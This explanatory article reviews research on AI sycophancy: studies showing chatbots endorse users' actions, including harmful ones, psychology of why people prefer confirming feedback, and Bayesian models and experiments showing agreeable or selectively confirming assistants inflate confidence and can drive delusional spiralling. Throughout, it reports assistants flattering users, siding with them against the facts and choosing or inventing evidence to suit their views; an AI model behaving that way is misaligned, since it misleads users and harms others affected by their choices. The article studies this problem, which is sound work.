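# Effects of sycophantic AI on users' beliefs, confidence and behaviour

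## What AI sycophancy is and how its effects on people are measured

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with its users, flatter them or validate them more than the facts or the situation warrant. These assistants are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. People bring them factual questions, political arguments and, increasingly, private troubles. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. An assistant that takes the user's side too readily might make people surer of a mistaken belief, or less inclined to apologise after a quarrel. Researchers have begun to run experiments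 to test whether it does.

The term comes from human relations, where a sycophant flatters powerful people for gain. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) rejects the label as incoherent because a language model has nothing to gain. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, keep the word but attribute the behaviour to training data and design choices rather than to a motive. The disagreement matters little for studying effects on users, who read the same reply either way.

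### Four behaviours under one name

Much of the early research on language models looked at agreement with false claims. In a typical test, researchers ask the assistant a question, object when it answers correctly and record whether it changes its answer. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes one such test, SycEval, which used questions from mathematics and medicine and found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of interactions. That total includes cases where the user's objection was correct and the assistant was right to change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) adds that an objection may contain real evidence, so a changed answer can be a reasonable update.

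When an assistant endorses what a user has done or plans to do, there is usually no fact to check the reply against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting their literal statement.

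Sycophancy can also take the form of overt praise of the user. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, describe an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues that rated the intensity of such praise in 20-turn conversations. Through the developer API, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.77. Praise can accompany an honest correction, so these scores do not show whether a model's answers were candid or correct.

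An assistant can also be sycophantic by giving only the facts that support the user's view. Every sentence may be true, so a test for false claims would miss the slant. In experiments on political opinion summarised by Iyer, Rathje and colleagues built separate assistants to distinguish this from validation alone. Some gave facts that supported the user's view, while others supported the view without giving any facts.

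A model can do badly on one test of sycophancy and well on another. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests social sycophancy. Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, cited in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026), 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem, but their ratings of individual cases agreed at only 0.184 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Interpreting a finding about "sycophancy" therefore requires checking which behaviour the researchers measured.

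Sycophancy may come partly from how developers train assistants. They first train a model to continue text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then collect human judgments of which of two answers is better and adjust the model toward the preferred kind. People often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them, so this last stage can reward agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that this usual explanation is the main one. They ran three sycophancy tests on saved copies of three open models from each stage of training. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the big commercial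 assistants do not publish comparable records, so human preferences may contribute more to sycophancy in those assistants.

### How common it is

The most cited figures come from the first study in Cheng and colleagues, which tested eleven models on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a human. The models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than the humans did.
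- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In all 2,000 the readers had blamed the poster; the models sided with the poster in 51%.
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, among them lying, forgery and self-harm. The models endorsed 47%.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, three of Meta's Llama models, two from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same work that the tests ran from March to August 2025. The version of GPT-4o they tested was older than the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering.

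The "49% more often" is a gap in percentage points (the body of the article has 48). Humans endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models, on the preprint's figures, in about 87%, which is more than twice as often. But these rates exclude replies that took no explicit stance, which were the majority: between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions, and between 64% and 92% of its replies to the harmful statements. The researchers excluded them because two human annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply endorsed or criticised an action, but only 49% of the time when they also had to tell tacit endorsement from neutrality. Excluding them raises the endorsement rates. GPT-5's rate of 57% on harmful statements is based on 502 of about 6,400 replies, so it explicitly endorsed about 4% of all the statements. If explicit endorsements of advice-seekers are counted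 as a share of all replies, two of the eleven models, Qwen and the smaller Mistral, endorse less often than humans.

The average for harmful statements also hides a wide spread, from 22% for Qwen and 25% for Gemini to 71% for DeepSeek.

The human rate in the Reddit comparison is zero because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned. They also told the models to give only a verdict, and choosing between the two verdicts at random would have cleared half the posters. The models' rate of 51% therefore shows that they disagreed with the forum, but only suggests that they favour whoever is asking. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56%. A better test gives the model two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side, and counts how often it clears both narrators. Random verdicts would clear both a quarter of the time.

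Klem and Peters ran this two-sided test on newer models, along with three of ELEPHANT's other measures: validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing of events. They gave each model the same prompts through the API (the programming interface developers use) and through the consumer website. The table shows the share of replies that counted as sycophantic, with all four measures pooled.

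| Model | Developers' API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These numbers cannot be compared with the 2025 ones to establish a trend, because ELEPHANT counts softened criticism and sympathy that may be appropriate. They do show that the behaviour had not gone away, and they suggest that testing through the API, the usual laboratory method, understates the sycophancy most of the public encounters. DeepSeek is the exception. On the two-sided test, it cleared both narrators in 82% of pairs through the API and 43% on its website. Test prompts may also mislead because, as *SyPS* (2026) observes, real users seldom describe a situation neutrally; they show confidence or distress, or ask for reassurance, and models respond to those cues.

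### One dilemma, four assistants

Researchers need an experiment to find out how the replies affect a reader. For example, Cheng and colleagues used a dilemma in theirs about a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant. At Christmas, in his brother's house, he quietly tells his parents and later his siblings, who have grown suspicious. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and she cries for the rest of the day after his brother tells her the news. The Reddit forum judged that the man was in the wrong.

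A **sycophantic assistant** takes the user's side. In the experiment, it assured him that sharing joyful news is natural, that he had been as careful as circumstances allowed and that he should not feel guilty. For live conversations, researchers make the model sycophantic with a system prompt, a standing instruction hidden from the participant. Their prompt instructed the model to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

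A **neutral assistant** would describe how the day looked to him and how it looked to his sister-in-law, and let him judge for himself. Because models tend to affirm users even without instructions to do so, Ibrahim and colleagues needed one model call to write a reply and a second to remove any validating language.

A **challenging assistant** would ask him why he told his parents in that house, three weeks after the miscarriage, when he could have told them privately another time. Ibrahim and colleagues produced this behaviour by adding a hidden exchange to the conversation, in which the user appears to ask for flaws in his own reasoning. The critical assistant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments went further, because it was told from the start that the user's actions were "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

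A **default assistant** gets no instruction about how far to agree. Cheng and colleagues got the sycophantic reply above from GPT-4o without any such instruction, so in this case the sycophantic and default replies are the same. They could differ a good deal on another topic or with another model.

Some experiments add a group that talks to no assistant. Comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one measures the effect of affirmation. Comparing it with a challenging assistant combines the effects of affirmation and criticism, which can make sycophancy look more powerful than it is. Comparing it with a default assistant measures what the added instruction changes relative to a product already in use, while comparing it with the no-chat group measures the effect of the whole conversation, including any effect of thinking the matter over. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition,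 and they report that people often read supposedly neutral replies as tacit approval.

### From a conversation to a number

To measure a sycophantic assistant's effect, a study has to assign participants to assistants at random. People who seek out an agreeable chatbot may already be surer of themselves, so a survey that found them more certain afterwards would not show that the chatbot was the cause. Random assignment spreads stubborn people, and people with a good case, about evenly across the groups, so any later difference between the groups comes from the assistants or from chance.

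Researchers also have to check that the assistants behaved as instructed, which is called a manipulation check. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models beforehand, had another model grade a sample of the conversations and asked participants how validated or challenged they had felt. Cheng and colleagues fed the conversations from their live experiment to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions. Both models endorsed the users' actions at rates close to those of the sycophantic assistant, so in this respect the assistant was similar to products already on sale.

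After the conversation, participants answer questions, often on a scale from 1 to 7: how far they were in the right, say, or whether they should apologise. To compare results across different scales, researchers often convert the difference between two groups into an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of the sycophantic group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. If the sycophantic group averages 4.9, the neutral group averages 4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time when *d* is 0.2 and about 71% of the time when it is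 0.8, compared with 50% when it is zero. Values of *d* are not fully comparable, though, because Ibrahim and colleagues calculate it with one kind of standard deviation for single measurements and another for measurements repeated over weeks.

Any such estimate is affected by chance, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this creates. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. With 400 people in each group, a *d* of 0.2 has an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.34, so the effect is probably real but might be trivial. With 50 in each group, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.59, so the effect could be in either direction.

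Measuring many outcomes can also produce false findings by chance. A team that measures twenty outcomes, none of which the assistant affects, should still expect one of them to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. If the team could choose to report only that outcome, the published result would mean very little. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study by publicly posting their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. Cheng and colleagues preregistered their three experiments on people and also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Researchers sometimes depart from their plans, and Ibrahim and colleagues list their own departures, including the use of a simpler statistical model than the one they had promised. The simpler model let participants differ in their starting level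 but not in how fast they changed from week to week.

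## Why people prefer feedback that confirms them: experiments from before chatbots

Decades before people could chat with language models, psychologists studied whether people would rather hear that they are right or that they may be wrong. Most people lean toward hearing that they are right, and an agreeing assistant gives them this without their having to look for it. Researchers also disagreed about people who think badly of themselves, because the two main theories make opposite predictions about the feedback they will want.

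### Choosing what to read

In 1961 Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose a speech arguing for either side. The mothers overwhelmingly chose the speech that favoured their own view. Psychologists call this preference selective exposure. The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that once people have committed to a view or a decision, conflicting information makes them uncomfortable, so they look for support and avoid challenges.

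In most later experiments, a participant makes a decision or states an opinion, then picks articles from a short list, typically two that support it and two that oppose it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for supporting information was *d* = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). This *d* compares two kinds of article, whereas the one defined earlier compares two groups of people. A *d* of 0.36 means that someone choosing between a supporting and an opposing article would pick the supporting one about 66% of the time.

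The preference varied a great deal between experiments, and Hart and colleagues explain the variation by two motives, defending one's view and getting things right. Several of their results fit the defensive motive:

- On issues tied to people's values, such as abortion, *d* was 0.51. On other issues it was 0.24.
- Closed-minded participants had a *d* of 0.69 and open-minded ones 0.11, though only six groups of each kind were available.
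- People with little confidence in their view had a *d* of 0.45, against 0.23 for confident people. Someone who doubts that she can answer an objection has more reason to avoid it.
- When the articles came from novices rather than experts, the preference disappeared. A weak opponent is no threat, and a weak ally is little help.

The preference reversed, to *d* = −0.39, when the opposing information was more useful for a task participants had to do. People preparing for a debate, for instance, often wanted to read the other side's arguments. This is thin evidence for Hart and colleagues' conclusion that people also want to be accurate, because it comes from only 11 groups, four of them in a single experiment on abortion in which participants had to prepare the case against their own position. Also, people who study opposing arguments in order to rebut them are not trying to find out whether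 they are wrong.

People were no more even-handed when the issue had consequences for them, such as a prize for a correct choice or a risk to their health, which is a better test of the accuracy motive. Their preference for confirming information was *d* = 0.39 with such consequences and 0.35 without them. High stakes may therefore not make people want the truth when they seek advice about real quarrels and decisions.

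These experiments recorded what people, mostly university students, chose to read, but did not measure whether the reading made them more confident. Participants could also see which articles supported their views, whereas someone asking a chatbot a question may not notice that the question's wording invites a yes. Psychologists call the habit of asking such questions the positive test strategy.

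### Praise or recognition

Much of what people ask assistants is about themselves, such as whether they behaved well or whether their work is any good. According to self-enhancement theory, people want to think well of themselves, so they welcome praise. William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. They form a view of themselves from how others treat them and use it to predict how their dealings with people will go. Even a flattering evaluation makes the social world less predictable if it contradicts that view.

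Self-enhancement theory predicts that people want praise, and self-verification theory predicts that they want feedback that confirms what they already believe about themselves. Both theories therefore predict that people with a good opinion of themselves will want praise. But if someone believes he is incompetent, self-verification theory predicts that he will want feedback confirming it, while self-enhancement theory predicts that he will still want praise.

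Swann (1997) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people whether they would prefer to interact with someone who had a favourable or an unfavourable impression of them. People with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator, and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. Swann counts more than a dozen replications.

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) examined what participants said aloud while choosing between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. The need for a predictable and coherent picture of themselves best explained why people with negative self-views chose the unfavourable one, though they did not enjoy the criticism. According to *The self and identity negotiation*, one person with low self-esteem said the favourable evaluator "sounded good" but chose the unfavourable one, who seemed to know them.

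*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) compared self-enhancement and self-verification across the published experiments. It expressed each as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The self-enhancement figure measures how much better people in general responded to favourable than to unfavourable feedback. The self-verification figure measures how much their response depended on whether the feedback matched their view of themselves.

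| Response to feedback | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging and explaining it | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings about it | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Choosing feedback or evaluators | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Praise tends to make people feel better whatever they think of themselves, but their judgment of it depends more on whether it fits how they see themselves. For judgments of accuracy alone, the two motives were almost equally strong, at 0.31 and 0.33. The difference in what people chose is also very small, and it doesn't show that people with low self-esteem generally avoid praise.

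Swann and Kwang also published averages that include the studies they excluded as unfair tests. No figure in the table differs from the matching average by more than 0.05, and the same motive is strongest in each row. This comparison is a useful check because Swann devised one of the competing theories, so the exclusions might have favoured his side.

*Consistency over flattery*, by Ayduk and colleagues, disputes the middle row. The studies behind that row asked participants how they felt, and people have some conscious control over what they report. Ayduk and colleagues instead measured blood pressure and creative performance, and found signs of self-verification there too. If they are right, unfamiliar praise may unsettle people who say they liked it.

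Self-verification has limits. A relationship can keep confirming people's self-views only if it lasts, so Kwang and Swann expect people to avoid criticism that may lead to rejection. In an experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, the unfavourable evaluation came with rejection, and the self-verification effect was strongly negative (*r* = −0.62). Praise can also be too high for people who think well of themselves. In a study of married couples, people with positive self-views were less intimate with a spouse who rated them extremely favourably.

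### Feeling understood

People who confide in someone may want to feel understood rather than to be told whether they are right. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988 that intimacy develops when one person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first feels understood, validated and cared for. Reis later called this feeling perceived responsiveness. It depends on how the response seems to the person who confided, so a partner who understands perfectly but does not show it will not produce it.

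Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chatbots in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked participants how much a chatbot had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

A sycophantic assistant should score well on such a scale, since it tells users that their feelings and actions make sense. But validation in Reis's sense means respect for a person's experience, which does not require agreement about who was right. For example, a friend could tell the man who announced his wife's pregnancy so soon after his sister-in-law's miscarriage that he should have waited, while showing that she understands how hard it was to keep the news to himself. On Reis's account, he could still feel close to her, and a challenging assistant that showed the same understanding could have the same effect. According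 to self-verification theory, a person who thinks little of himself may also take generous praise as a sign that the speaker does not know him.

### Flattery from a computer and from a shop

These theories were about how people respond to other people. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether a computer could flatter people too. They had 41 participants work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave one group praise they had reason to think was sincere, a second group praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest plain feedback without praise.

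Participants who received empty praise were in a better mood than those who received plain feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of participants who received sincere praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person. They attributed this to people applying social habits to computers without thinking, so that they respond to a computer's compliment as they usually respond to compliments, even though they don't believe the computer admires them.

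With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences. An estimated *d* of zero between sincere and empty praise would have had a confidence interval of roughly −0.75 to 0.75, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect of sincerity. The comparison between empty praise and plain feedback is more reliable. Du and colleagues, who reviewed this research, also report that flattery from computers improves people's mood and their ratings of the computer even when they know it is insincere or inaccurate.

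Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta asked how flattery could work on people who see through it. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) distinguishes an immediate, automatic liking for the flatterer from a considered judgment, which is less favourable because the person allows for the flatterer's motive. A person may hold both attitudes at once.

In one experiment, described by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where the research was done, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured both their immediate and their more considered responses to the store, and three days later asked again about their attitudes and whether they intended to shop there.

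The students took the store's motive into account in their considered judgments, but their initial liking for the store persisted alongside them. That liking mattered more than the considered judgments, according to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. The journal's summary, quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, adds that the liking had the greater influence after a delay and held up better when the attitude came under attack. Chan and Sengupta argue that correcting for the motive does not erase the first reaction but creates a second attitude, which takes deliberate effort to recall. A shopper three days later may not make that effort.

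The flattery in this experiment made students like the store that flattered them, though they knew nothing else about it. Nobody tested whether they came to believe the compliments. The chatbot equivalent would be users liking an assistant whose praise they do not take seriously. Whether users also accept its judgment about a quarrel is a separate question, and it matters more for the other people involved.

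Chan and Sengupta's finding that people's automatic reaction favours praise is also in some tension with the work of Ayduk and colleagues, who found involuntary signs that people prefer feedback consistent with their self-views. Both could be right if most of the students already thought well of themselves, because praise would then have matched those views.

### What the theories predict for an AI assistant

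All of these theories predict that most users will prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Hart and colleagues' results suggest that this preference will be strongest when values are involved and the user feels unsure, as is the case for many people who ask for advice after a quarrel.

Users should also tend to see the agreement as fair. Kwang and Swann found that feedback seems more accurate to people both when it is pleasant and when it fits their view of themselves. For someone who already believes that he behaved well, "you did nothing wrong" meets both conditions, so he has little reason to think of it as flattery.

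The prediction that agreement will make users more certain has less direct evidence behind it. In Swann's theory, people grow surer of a self-view as others confirm it, and an assistant could do so many times a day. But the selective exposure studies measured what people chose, and the flattery experiments mostly measured what they liked. Receiving support may also weaken people's preference for more of it. In Hart and colleagues' data, that preference was *d* = 0.16 among people who had just received support for their view, compared with 0.38 among people who had received neither support nor challenge. However, the difference disappeared when Hart and colleagues looked only at experiments that had varied the support.

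Chan and Sengupta's findings imply that an assistant's flattery may influence even users who know that it flatters everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues have since tested this possibility with warning labels. Users may also discount an assistant's flattery less than the students discounted the store's, because the students could see that the store wanted their money, whereas an assistant has no obvious motive of its own. Du and colleagues point out that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders who may ridicule the flattery, while a conversation with a chatbot usually has no audience.

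The clearest exceptions come from self-verification theory. Suppose a woman who has long believed that she is a bad mother tells an assistant so. It could praise her or agree with her, and either reply would be sycophantic if the facts did not support it. Self-enhancement theory predicts that she will prefer the praise, whereas self-verification theory predicts that she will find the agreement more believable and may seek more of it. Fear of rejection, which makes people avoid critics, should restrain her less with a chatbot than with a friend, because the chatbot will not reject her. Self-verification theory makes this prediction only for firmly held self-views, so it does not cover a generally confident person who suspects that she was wrong on one occasion.

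Hart and colleagues' data suggest another exception, which depends on the task rather than the person. A manager who must defend a plan to a sceptical board the next morning needs to know the objections, so she may well prefer an assistant that raises them.

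## A mathematical account of how agreement raises confidence, and its test

The older experiments left open whether agreement makes people more confident in their beliefs. In February 2026, Batista and Griffiths gave a mathematical reason to expect that it does, even for someone who reasons perfectly, and tested the prediction on people. Their argument is about the examples and facts an assistant picks, not praise.

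### Evidence that comes from the user's own guess

The user in their model is Bayesian, which means that she gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever she sees new data:

*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*h*) is her belief in hypothesis *h* before she sees the data *d*, and *p*(*h* | *d*) is her belief afterwards. The term *p*(*d* | *h*) is the probability of the data if *h* is true, and *p*(*d*) is the probability she gave the data across all her hypotheses.

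Each exchange has three steps:

1. The user states a guess, *g*.
2. The assistant gives her an example drawn from *p*(*d* | *g*), the examples she would expect to see if her guess were true, instead of drawing one from the world.
3. She treats the example as independent evidence about the world and updates her belief.

Her only mistake is to treat the example as evidence, when the assistant would have given her the same kind of example whatever the truth was. If she knew how the assistant had chosen it, Bayes' rule would leave her belief unchanged.

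Suppose an urn is either mostly red (80% red balls, 20% blue) or mostly blue (20% red, 80% blue). The user gives "mostly red" a probability of 0.60 and says so. The assistant never looks in the urn. It reports draws from an imaginary urn that is mostly red. If the first ball is red, her belief becomes:

(0.60 × 0.8) ÷ (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2) = 0.48 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.86

A second red ball raises her confidence to 0.96 and a third raises it to 0.99, although she knows no more about the urn than when she started.

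Now take 100 users who all start at 0.60, and assume that people voice a guess as often as they believe it, so that 60 of them say "mostly red" and 40 say "mostly blue". Of the 60, 48 see a red ball and 12 a blue one. Of the 40, 8 see a red ball and 32 a blue one. That makes 56 users who saw red and moved up to 0.86, and 44 who saw blue and moved down to 0.27. Their average belief in "mostly red" is:

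0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60

The average has not moved, and the same holds for any set of hypotheses. Across all the guesses that users might state, the assistant's examples appear with probability Σ *p*(*g*) × *p*(*d* | *g*), which is just *p*(*d*), what the users expected to see in the first place. The average belief after one example is therefore:

Σ *p*(*d*) × *p*(*h* | *d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)

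The sums run over all possible examples. The last step holds because the probabilities of all the examples under any one hypothesis add up to 1.

Each user, however, has become more certain. After one ball, the average probability that users give to the colour they now favour has risen from 0.60 to 0.80. If the balls had come from the real urn and the users' starting beliefs had been reasonable, about 80 of the 100 would now be right. With the sycophantic assistant, 56 favour red and 44 favour blue, so at most 56 are right. After many more draws, about 60 users will be practically certain that the urn is mostly red and about 40 that it is mostly blue, regardless of what it contains. If the assistant had been honest and the urn mostly blue, one draw would have lowered the average belief in "mostly red" from 0.60 to 0.39, and further draws would have brought it close to zero.

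Whether the average belief stays constant depends on the assumption about what people say. If all 100 users named the more likely colour, red, their average belief would rise to 0.74 after one ball, and they would still grow more certain without learning anything about the urn. When people start out on both sides of a question, their average opinion can stay the same while almost everyone becomes more certain, so an experiment also has to measure certainty or extremity.

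### Finding a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes how Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 is using the positive test strategy. They will hear that the triple fits, but it fits both rules, so they won't learn that their guess is wrong. The strategy can expose a wrong guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, as *Failing to Falsify* notes, but not if every example of the guess also fits the rule.

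In the new version the hidden rule was "even numbers". Participants stated a guess, and an AI agent supplied further triples. All the triples fitted the true rule, so the agent could mislead people only by its choice of examples. The 557 participants were spread over five conditions:

| Triples came from | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| An agent told to disconfirm the participant's guess | 14.1% |
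| An agent told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| An agent told to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour | 5.9% |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. A random triple such as 14-2-88 immediately contradicts the guess "numbers that go up by two", but an assistant that starts from the user's guess is unlikely to offer such a triple.

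Participants also rated how likely their guess was to be right. Between the first and third rounds, these ratings rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming agent and 5.4 with the default model. They fell by an average of 20.6 points with the disconfirming agent and 56.8 with random triples. The difference between the default model and random triples is very large (*d* = 1.92), but nearly all of it comes from the fall in the random group. The rise with the default model is itself small (*d* = 0.24), so the model's main effect in this task was to keep people from doubting guesses that they should have doubted.

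Confirming examples also raised the confidence of people who were wrong. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming agent and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one.

People discovered the rule 8.4% of the time with the confirming agent and 14.1% of the time with the disconfirming agent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that selected examples keep people from finding the rule therefore comes mainly from the comparison with random triples, which led people to the rule twice as often as the disconfirming agent did. This may be because an agent trying to contradict a guess still chooses its examples around that guess, whereas random triples show the whole range of what the rule allows. If so, a challenging assistant may make people less sure of a mistaken belief without helping them much to find the right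 one.

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default model was equivalent to the confirming agent. They tested whether the two differed by less than a set margin of 11.9 percentage points for discovery and 11.3 points for confidence. Both margins are larger than the figures being compared, so the test is weak evidence that the two agents have the same effect.

Uneven dropout between conditions is another weakness. If people who found the random triples baffling gave up, those who stayed may have been better at puzzles. But dropout alone is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if everyone who left would have failed, counting them would lower the random group's success rate from 29.5% to 5.9% only if four-fifths of the group had left.

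Nobody had a stake in the puzzle's answer, so it is harder to say how far the result applies elsewhere. Batista and Griffiths expect that the effect could be either weaker or stronger for political and social beliefs. People hold these beliefs more firmly, which leaves less room for change, but developers also tune models to avoid giving offence on such subjects. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts shift political opinions more than validation does, which fits the mathematical model. The default AI model may also have confirmed people's guesses for a reason other than sycophancy, since it could have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it, but the effect on the user is the same.

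### Spiralling belief in an ideal reasoner

The assistant in the urn example gives the user no information about the world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that sometimes does. Its aim is to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots.

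Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who has to decide between a true claim and a false one, and starts at 50–50. In each round she voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The assistant privately looks at several pieces of real evidence, then gives her one report. With probability *π*, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever evidence will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, which may be invented. Otherwise it picks a real piece at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 10,000 such conversations and counted how many ended in what they call catastrophic spiralling, where the user becomes nearly certain of the false claim.

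A spiral can start by chance when the user voices the false claim early on and the assistant supports it. She then becomes slightly more likely to voice it again, which brings more support. When the user believes the assistant is impartial, spirals become more common as *π* rises. Konigsberg (2026) simulated the same model again in *The Sycophancy Externality*, and such a user ended up deluded in about 45% of conversations at a high sycophancy rate.

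This trusting user is an "ideal Bayesian" only in the sense that, like the user in Batista and Griffiths' model, she reasons perfectly from a false assumption about where her evidence comes from. Chandra and colleagues therefore tried two remedies, restricting the assistant to true evidence and making the user aware that it might be sycophantic. The table shows how often spirals occurred, compared with an assistant that is always impartial (*π* = 0).

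| | Assistant may invent evidence | Assistant reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User trusts the assistant | Rises steeply with *π* | Lower, but already above the impartial level at *π* = 0.1 |
| User knows it may be sycophantic | Much lower; above the impartial level for *π* from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 | Low, but above the impartial level from *π* = 0.2 upwards |

A strict rule against false statements helps but does not solve the problem, because the assistant can still choose which true things to mention.

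Knowing about the sycophancy protects the user well. The informed user starts by treating every value of *π* as equally likely and infers the real one from how often the replies suit her. If the assistant is very sycophantic, she soon notices, discounts what it reports and stays near 50–50, avoiding the false belief but not learning the truth. Moderate sycophancy is more dangerous to her because it is harder to spot. An assistant that selects among true facts also misleads informed users more often than one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

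Probability theory also limits how often an informed user can become nearly certain of a false claim. If she starts at 50–50 and correctly understands how the assistant chooses its replies, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. This is because, when one claim is true, the evidence can become 99 times as probable under the other claim in at most 1 conversation in 99. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title is accurate, but the large effects occur in the user who wrongly trusts the assistant. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter when a product has a billion users.

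These figures don't predict how many real people will spiral. The informed user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant picks its replies, and lacks only how often it is sycophantic. Someone who has read a warning about sycophancy knows much less. But real people also hear from friends, colleagues and newspapers, and *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises the existing models for leaving out all such influences.

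Konigsberg also looked at how the user influences others, by adding a friend who talks to the user afterwards and treats the user's reports as honest evidence. After ten rounds with a user who had trusted a fully sycophantic assistant, the friend's belief had shifted by about 10%. Informed users almost never became deluded, yet they passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as trusting users did. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people around her.

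That conclusion depends on Konigsberg's measure of distortion, which is the distance between the friend's final belief and the belief she would have reached if the user had talked to an impartial assistant. By this measure, a user who has learned nothing also causes distortion, because an impartial assistant would have given the user something true to pass on. Heavy sycophancy leaves informed users near 50–50, so much of the distortion measured in their friends may come from missing knowledge rather than false belief.

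### Whether certain users get more agreement

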